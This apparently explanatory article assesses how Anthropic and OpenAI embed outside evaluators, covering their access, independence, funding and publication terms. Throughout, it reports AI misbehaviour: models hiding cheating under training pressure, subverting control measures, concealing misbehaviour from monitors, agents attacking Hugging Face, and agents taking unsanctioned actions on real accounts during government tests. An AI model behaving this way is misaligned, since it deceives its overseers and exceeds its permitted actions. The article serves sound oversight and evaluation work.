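Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can require redactions within set categories. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

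METR's recommendations to developers give a good idea of what such a team would examine. METR divides the risk of losing control of AI into questions about alignment, control and acceleration:

- For alignment, evaluators study the company's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.
- For control, they ask whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm.
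- For acceleration, they estimate how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI.

Working inside a company could help an evaluator find out whether training has suppressed evidence of misbehaviour. If a developer catches its model cheating and trains it until the cheating is no longer visible, the model may have stopped cheating or may have learned to hide it. A test of the finished model could give the same clean result in either case. An evaluator could use the training records to see what the developer penalised and when, and so judge how much to trust that result. In its 2025 sabotage review, METR had to ask Anthropic about this kind of training pressure, and the company's first answer was wrong. An evaluator with access to the records could check such an answer directly.

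METR has already published one assessment based on its deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has begun early discussions with Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has warned that access alone is not enough, EconoTimes reports. Solaiman said that evaluators also need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Evaluators who test only a model, Solaiman added, may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Embedded evaluators are better placed to test the two together because the company's own version of that software is on site.

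### OpenAI's four assignments

OpenAI had already let outsiders in for a three-week exercise. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked the company's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in October.

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are more ambitious, but each covers a particular assignment. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

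Apollo Research has the broadest of the four assignments. Its six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or about 24 months of one person's work if all of them are there full time. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks any developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue:

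1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Outsiders with only the finished model could make some progress on the second claim but very little on the others. For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of how staff intervened in training, and the behaviour its monitors flagged.

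The claims also depend on each other. If a model can hide its reasoning, clean test results and clean logs are both weaker evidence that it is safe. The third claim, which one recorded attempt would disprove, is especially hard to establish because finding no attempts could mean that nobody logged or recognised them. METR warned in October that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which makes an empty log even less reassuring.

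METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. According to the terms in Mowshowitz, it can sample versions of the model from that run, examine records of what the model did during training and testing, and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to another METR assessment of its monitoring.

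Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests themselves, which matters because a company can pass all its own tests if they are poor. For six weeks from early December, its staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts, and selected alignment tests that OpenAI hasn't published. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the people Transluce sends. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

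Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is supplementation, meaning help with the developer's own work.

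### How the two programmes compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Outsiders | METR, with six people; SecureBio; Accenture | Apollo Research, with six people; METR; Transluce; Goodfire |
| Duration | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, which plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
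| Access | For METR, similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assignment |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models, beginning with AI-driven acceleration of research | Subversion; misbehaviour in one large training run; the quality of internal tests; model internals |
| Main weakness | Depends heavily on one small team | May miss problems that fall outside the assignments |

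OpenAI's programme uses four organisations with different methods, which together are less likely to have a blind spot than a single team is. Critics tend to overlook this advantage, but Mowshowitz, who is critical of the terms, considers all four good choices. Anthropic's programme lets one team see much more. Giving several teams that much access would be better still, but neither company has done so.

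There is little evidence that the other large developers have taken similar steps. Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, but did so months before the pledges. METR says xAI has given it access, as well as credit for running models. However, the company assessments on METR's list of updates between the pledges and 5 November all concerned Anthropic or OpenAI, and the list shows no embedded work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. All four had published safety policies by February 2025, so embedded evaluators could at least check the companies against those policies. The gap is a problem for Amodei's plan because a company that slows down has little assurance that these rivals are doing the same.

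### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Critics quickly objected that OpenAI's agreements don't provide the employee-like access that Altman promised, citing the limits on Slack and on conversations with staff. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow.

The critics' best evidence comes from Transluce, one of the participants, which writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. The statement is more credible because Transluce has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI itself says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, which is also less than Altman promised.

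OpenAI mostly defends itself by pointing to how deep the access is. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. This may well be true, and METR could end up knowing more about OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run than most of the company's employees do. But deep access to a few things doesn't address the critics' complaint that the access is too narrow.

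Broad access matters most for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. If engineers complain to each other that a monitor keeps failing on one group of machines, an evaluator who can read the company's internal messages might come across the complaint by accident. To find the same problem, an evaluator limited to an agreed set of monitoring records would have to know that something was missing from them.

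OpenAI also has a reasonable point about timing. It calls the agreements a first phase, and Transluce's plan for broader access in early 2027 supports this somewhat, though the two sides haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but he notes that the company said so without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, and he reads this as a possible retreat. As of early December, OpenAI hasn't kept that pledge, though it still could. The terms it offers Transluce in 2027 will be a fairly good sign of whether it intends to.

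Anthropic's programme deserves the same scepticism. The claim that METR sees what the company's risk-assessment teams see comes from Anthropic. METR's description of its October assessment as "high-access" supports the claim, but two months is a short time for METR to find out what it hasn't been shown.

### How much assurance the arrangements can give

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels apply to an audit's conclusions, not to the arrangement under which the audit is done, but the terms of that arrangement limit the level those conclusions could reach.

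METR is well enough placed at Anthropic to provide AAL-2, or moderate assurance, on questions it has had time to study. It has broad access to internal information and has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for more than a year. AAL-3 would require several years of work and access to the full internals of every model and complete computing records. Access equal to a risk-assessment team's may not include all those internals and records, and six people would struggle to examine them even if it did.

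At OpenAI, Apollo and METR could also reach AAL-2, but only within their assignments. Apollo has the months of time and the training records that this level requires. It is weakest on interviews, because AAL-2 expects auditors to speak to staff across several departments and OpenAI limits whom Apollo can freely talk to. Transluce's six weeks of work are closer to AAL-1, with a few features of AAL-2, such as a large collection of transcripts. Goodfire's work gets no level because it isn't an audit, though its researchers may see further into the models than anyone else.

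None of this amounts to AAL-2 for OpenAI as a whole, because four careful studies of selected models and one training run could all reach sound conclusions while a badly monitored system ran elsewhere in the company. Neither programme could reliably catch deliberate concealment. OpenAI decides which models and records its assessors see, and at Anthropic, METR would have to notice that something was missing from a very large collection of material.

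## Who are the outside evaluators, and what keeps them independent?

METR now has six people inside Anthropic, but it used to insist that it wasn't an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on both consisted of informal pilots. Its top priority then was the science of evaluation, and it wanted to build methods that any auditor could use. Developers have since turned to METR and a few similar organisations for work much closer to auditing, partly because so few others know how to do it.

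### Research organisations

METR is a nonprofit that began inside the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety group, and became independent in December 2023. Its website lists at least 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. METR has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer. More recently, it has studied whether agents might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. A team of six is about a quarter of the listed technical staff, so placing teams of that size at three more developers would occupy nearly all of them.

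METR is shorter of staff than of money. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic funding programme, its first funding on an institutional scale. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million, more than four times as much, in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 70 audits at $1 million each, the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit with moderate assurance, though METR also plans to spend the money on research and on investigating incidents.

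Hiring is harder. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in an earlier appeal for donations that adding excellent researchers and engineers was the central constraint on its work. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, she explains that METR has to follow the latest safety research to judge developers' increasingly complex arguments. It therefore recruits people who might otherwise work for those developers, and must compete with the developers' pay.

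The other research organisations have narrower specialities. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The nonprofit Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on biological risks. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that joined METR in attacking OpenAI's monitoring, studies how to keep control of a model that might be working against its developer. No single organisation has all of this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

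### Companies and governments

The commercial evaluators vary widely in size. Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI debug its training runs, is a startup backed by venture capital. Accenture is a listed consulting company with hundreds of thousands of employees. It could staff an audit practice faster than any nonprofit if it can find or train enough people who understand frontier models.

Some outside evaluators are security firms. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar's office in the US Congress identified Irregular as one of the company's outside evaluators and credited it with finding an incident involving OpenAI's models.

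Governments employ evaluators too. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Neither country requires developers to submit their models, so both bodies rely on voluntary agreements. The American center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

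Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose testing guidance auditors can already use. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) traces the network to November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and describes a new focus on the science of measurement. The UK AI Security Institute expects common methods to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. That would also help reveal an evaluator whose results are always more favorable than everyone else's.

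A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it does need the developer's cooperation. The British institute has shown that it will publish awkward findings anyway. On 4 August 2026, according to Casar's office, it revealed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests, both involving real accounts and services outside the test. But governments have their own interests, and one that is trying to attract AI investment may not welcome a report that puts a developer off.

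### Who pays, and in what form?

An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to soften this year's report, even if nobody asks them to. METR deals with this by taking no money from AI companies. In November 2026, for example, METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement.

METR's rule on donations used to be much looser. By Barnes's account, it would take money from individual employees of AI companies as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. That could have left it heavily dependent on people who worked for the companies it assessed. It now refuses any donation that a frontier company's employee makes or directs. An employee's money could in principle still reach METR through a pooled charitable fund, but only if someone else chose METR as the recipient, which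 removes most of the employee's influence.

METR still accepts valuable free use of developers' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, noting that several companies continued to give free access even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. METR could remove part of the conflict by buying tokens for public models at the normal price. It could also publish the value of what it receives, so that outsiders could judge how much it would lose by angering a company.

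### Other business and shares

Accenture's position is more awkward because it earns money when businesses trust Claude. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude and help clients adopt it. A harsh evaluation of Anthropic could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Putting the evaluators in a separate department would help a little, but they would still share a parent company with the people selling Claude. A better solution would be for Accenture to evaluate only developers whose products it doesn't sell, though there may not be any.

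Shares create a similar problem. Anthropic took part in the $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced in April 2025, so a company working inside OpenAI has OpenAI's main rival as a shareholder. The harm is probably small, because Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers rather than judging OpenAI. The problem would be much bigger if Goodfire judged Anthropic or compared the two companies.

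Individual evaluators may have a larger financial stake in a developer than their employers do. Someone who leaves a developer to become an evaluator may keep shares worth more than many years of a nonprofit salary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which may be enough for a consulting contract. Disclosing a large shareholding, however, tells readers about the conflict without removing it. It would be better to require the evaluator to sell the shares or stay off that company's audits.

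### Staff who change sides, and friends who don't

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had previously worked for outside evaluators. When they led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research. Korbak later became OpenAI's technical contact for METR. A former evaluator suits that job because he knows what an outside team needs to see.

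Evaluators who hope to join a developer, probably for much more money, may avoid making enemies there. People who move from a developer to an evaluator may go easy on work they helped design. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Financial auditors accept such rules, but there are many more accountants than people who can find the flaws in a frontier lab's safety argument. METR would lose some of its best candidates if they had to wait two years. It would lose fewer under a narrower rule that barred new hires only from auditing their former employer.

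Friendships between evaluators and company staff are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Friends inside a company may explain things that official documents leave out. But it's unpleasant to write that a friend's safety work is inadequate, especially when you share a workplace.

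METR could rent another office more easily than it could remove its researchers' personal ties, because AI safety is a small field in which people have often studied, worked or lived together. It could at least keep researchers off audits of companies where they have close personal ties. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports, so readers should expect some to remain.

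### Fear of losing access

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. If METR lost its access to Anthropic, six of its people would have to find other work, and the organisation would know much less about the most advanced models. It would also lose standing with donors who value that access. METR would be aware of these risks even if Anthropic never threatened it.

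Transluce has promised to report which of its access requests OpenAI refuses. This is a sensible remedy because it makes an unreasonable refusal embarrassing, although OpenAI can still refuse.

Alleged limits on access have already caused one public dispute. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company "may have limited an independent audit". The office acknowledged that OpenAI had given both organisations information. The claim that OpenAI limited the audit is an allegation, but an investigator who depends on the company for records would have trouble disproving it.

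Secrecy can hide this kind of pressure. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information known only within a small group. They apply to METR's relationships with developers and its funding, among other things. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use code names. Companies wouldn't share such models without this protection. But because of it, the public might never hear if a developer cut off an evaluator after a critical finding. A fixed-term contract that required the reasons for ending early to be published would help.

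### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators in, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter about the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has signatures from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and staff of several evaluation organisations, all in a personal capacity. It welcomes calls for embedding by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories want every frontier developer to accept at least these conditions:

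1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, gives them other significant business, or makes payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other and with its employees.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter, and any redaction process has a time limit and covers only specified interests such as security and privacy.
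4. Companies don't retaliate for unflattering findings or reasonable methods, and evaluators have funding that will survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The first condition would be hard to reconcile with Accenture evaluating Anthropic while training thousands of people to sell Claude. It is less clear how it applies to Goodfire, because a small shareholding isn't ownership in the ordinary sense. The condition would also allow a developer to pay its evaluator a flat fee. This is a compromise, because the developer can pay the same fee whatever the report says and then quietly choose another evaluator the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around like this. The letter's safeguard against this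 is its fourth condition, funding that continues after a bad report, but it doesn't specify where the money should come from.

Some of the signatories would gain if companies followed the letter. The chief executive of Transluce and employees of METR and SecureBio signed it, and their organisations would have more work if every developer had to embed several evaluators. But the letter's conflict-of-interest conditions apply to evaluators as well as developers, and many of the academics who signed have no evaluation business to promote.

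The Forum also has a standard called AEF-1, which sets terms for outside evaluations. The letter cites it as one example of how to codify conditions like these. Its early adopters are all evaluators: Transluce, in an evaluation concerning mental health; METR, in the Frontier Risk Report; and SecureBio, in its principles for AI work. This limits what adoption can achieve, because an evaluator can insist on good terms only if the company would rather accept them than go without the evaluation.

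METR's later work suggests that the terms can be uneven. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic offered deeper access, and they expected different terms in future. Still, METR didn't have full editorial control, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR had more control over the summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation, but still not full control. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text.

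### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and too easy for Anthropic to dismiss. As evidence of closeness, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure of social ties and shared offices, and compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably require METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

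METR's best reply is its record of disclosing such problems and reducing some of them. It told readers about the ties that Gyges cites. It takes no money from AI companies and has tightened its donation rule. Barnes publicly listed the organisation's conflicts even while asking for donations.

It has also disagreed with Anthropic in print, in 2025 over how much the company's alignment tests proved and in November 2026 over the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These disagreements are evidence that it isn't just trying to please Anthropic.

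But neither disagreement threatened a product. Both times, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, which may have been correct. A harder test would be a case in which METR thought a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic wanted to release it anyway, but no such case is public. So far, METR has shown that it will correct a developer's reasoning in public, but not that it would oppose a launch.

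METR has more money than readers might infer from Gyges's argument, but six people are still few to evaluate a company as large as Anthropic. They can investigate a handful of questions well, though they may not have noticed the most important one.

Gyges is right that METR wouldn't pass an accountant's independence test, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should stop using it. Applying the accountants' rules today would exclude many of the people best able to find flaws in Anthropic's reasoning, and their replacements might be independent but easy to fool. It would be more practical to add evaluators with different conflicts of interest. A team of security engineers who have never been to Constellation, or a government institute that doesn't depend on the same donors, could check both METR's work and Anthropic's. Ideally, the institute would not be the British one, which is among METR's donors.

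### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, so their independence is less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI gave its staff a reason to wonder whether doing so was safe around the start of October 2026, when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into it. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

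In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It has given no details in public. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. The company denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

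The three researchers give different accounts of what they were told:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but the department never finished the job.
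- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' joint letter states that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In that letter, which they published on 8 October, the researchers also denied leaking concerns to a news site about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

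The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to talk to METR and still have had a fair complaint about something he shared or how he shared it. It could also have used a minor breach to dismiss people who were causing it problems. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because a company may have legal and privacy reasons for not publishing details of a dismissal, and dismissed employees don't always know why they lost their jobs.

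The uncertainty is a problem for other employees. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI has noticed that a monitor keeps missing one kind of misbehaviour. The engineer knows that METR's main contact was dismissed, and that he blames his conversations with METR while OpenAI blames unspecified breaches of policy. Without knowing which disclosure crossed the line, a cautious engineer will say nothing or ask a manager first. The engineer would have reason to hesitate even if all three dismissals were justified.

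Later events partly allay the researchers' fears. OpenAI did not drop METR, and in November named it one of its first four embedded assessors. However, the programme's limits on conversations with staff do nothing to reassure the engineer, though the limits may have had other causes.

The fourth condition in the Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who speak to them, and the fifth asks for candid conversations without explaining what would make it safe to speak candidly. OpenAI could begin by listing in writing what staff may tell an evaluator without permission. It could also let evaluators ask its board's safety committee to examine the dismissal of anyone who had been helping them. The committee could see personnel records that the public can't and tell the evaluator whether the reasons given for the dismissal were valid.

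### Other ways to pay for audits

Most of these conflicts would be easier to manage if the developer neither chose its auditor nor decided whether to pay for another audit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. The main alternatives would let someone else make one or both of those decisions.

| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
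|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Pooled fund | All developers, by a fixed formula | The fund's managers | Developers may influence the fund together |
| Assignment | The developer, at a set fee | An independent body | The body may choose badly or favour some auditors |
| Insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
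| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors and the auditor | Money may dry up, and the developer can still refuse access |

A pooled fund would be cheap by the industry's standards. Two moderate-assurance audits a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $12 million a year, at the lowest estimate of $1 million per audit. No single company could cut an auditor's income after a bad report, but the companies might together pressure the fund's managers if they shared a grievance. They would probably share several, because they all want audits that are quick and avoid trade secrets.

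Having an independent third party pick the auditor and set the fee addresses the incentive more directly, because the auditor then gains nothing by being lenient. An experiment with pollution auditors in India has tested a version of this. Finding such a body would be difficult in frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum has the expertise, but it would be assigning work to people in its own circle.

Insurers have a better motive than most to want thorough audits, because they lose money if an auditor misses something. But an insurer that covers up to $1 billion of damage pays the same whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay for more scrutiny of the worst cases, which are the ones METR mostly studies. It is also unclear which AI risks insurers will be allowed to exclude. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle that quickly and to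 require explicit cover from the frontier developers they buy from. Insurance might then support routine audits for misuse and data theft, with somebody else paying for the study of catastrophes.

Philanthropy already funds METR, and its great advantage is that the money does not come from the companies under review. But donors have their own opinions about AI, and an evaluator whose supporters worry about catastrophe may find it awkward to report that there is little to worry about. Barnes's warning about soaring pay is another reason not to rely on philanthropy forever. If developers keep getting richer, donors will have to give more each year to keep the same evaluators.

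None of these arrangements ensures that the auditor is competent. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and special endorsements for particular skills, supervised by an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit corporation that inspects the firms auditing listed companies. The new body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would also have to adapt as fast as the private sector. In the meantime, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or an AI insurance company, so some of them were proposing supervision of their own employers.

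An overseer could also ease the trade-off between independence and expertise by phasing in its rules. It could start by requiring auditors to disclose every conflict of interest and by barring the worst ones, such as holding shares in the company under audit. It could add cooling-off periods and limits on other business as more people learn the work, since imposing every rule at once might leave nobody to accredit. Developers would go on choosing their own auditors if the overseer waited for a large supply of perfectly independent experts.

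## Who decides what the public may read?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still need the developer's permission to publish. Their contract determines what the developer can remove, change or delay.

### What the contracts allow

A publication veto lets a company stop a report from appearing. Anthropic had a veto over the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which covered part of the company's August risk report, but didn't use it. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers changed only minor points of wording and methodology. This is good evidence about that review but weak evidence about vetoes in general, because the public never sees a vetoed review or the note in it disclosing the veto. Even an unused veto can affect a report if evaluators soften their draft to make sure it is published.

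Anthropic has since agreed to terms under which it cannot veto the risk analyses that METR's embedded team publishes, the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company kept a right to redact, which is milder because the report still appears, but how much milder depends on what it can remove. Removing only instructions for making weapons would leave most arguments intact, but a right to remove anything non-public may leave the published report with conclusions and few reasons for them.

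Some contracts let the company edit the auditor's text. For example, Anthropic could edit METR's (2026) summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had to approve the final version, so it could have rejected a misleading change. But edits, unlike redactions, leave no visible mark, so readers can't tell which sentences the company altered.

Companies can also request delays in publication, as OpenAI's November announcement allows it to do with its embedded assessors' work. A short delay lets a company fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but a long one could hold back a report until after the launch it should have informed.

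An unusual rule in Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the gap in the monitor's records. The rule keeps gossip and faulty memories out of the report. But Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it heard, and in a small team managers could easily guess who said it.

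The best protection for readers is the evaluator's right to tell them that something is missing. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how refusals and redactions limit its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit helps, though many unfavourable findings will also be confidential.

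| Engagement | Company's power over the text | Use so far | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review for METR, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | None | That Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Heavy | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
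| Apollo's work at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI can ask for redaction of confidential information, and must attest to staff information that Apollo can't establish independently | Reports still to come | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Redaction mattered most in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026. The work ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei called on the industry to slow down, to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over those eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data.

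Anthropic gave METR measurements from pretraining (in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning, computing and headcount figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance.

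Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer to 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, and progress on them may not carry over to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run.

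The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

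Using models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace had increased by 90% in total, the other factors had raised it by a little under 20%.

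The interviewees gave different accounts. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but tried far more of them with AI. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Employees who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait a week for computing time and then fail.

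METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what they hid. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

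### Which conclusions can a reader check?

The benchmark estimate is the easiest to check, because outsiders can test the released models and see how the result changes under METR's other assumptions. But they can't settle that way whether progress has entered a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump in ability when Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores make a lasting acceleration more plausible, but nobody can reproduce those scores without Anthropic's help.

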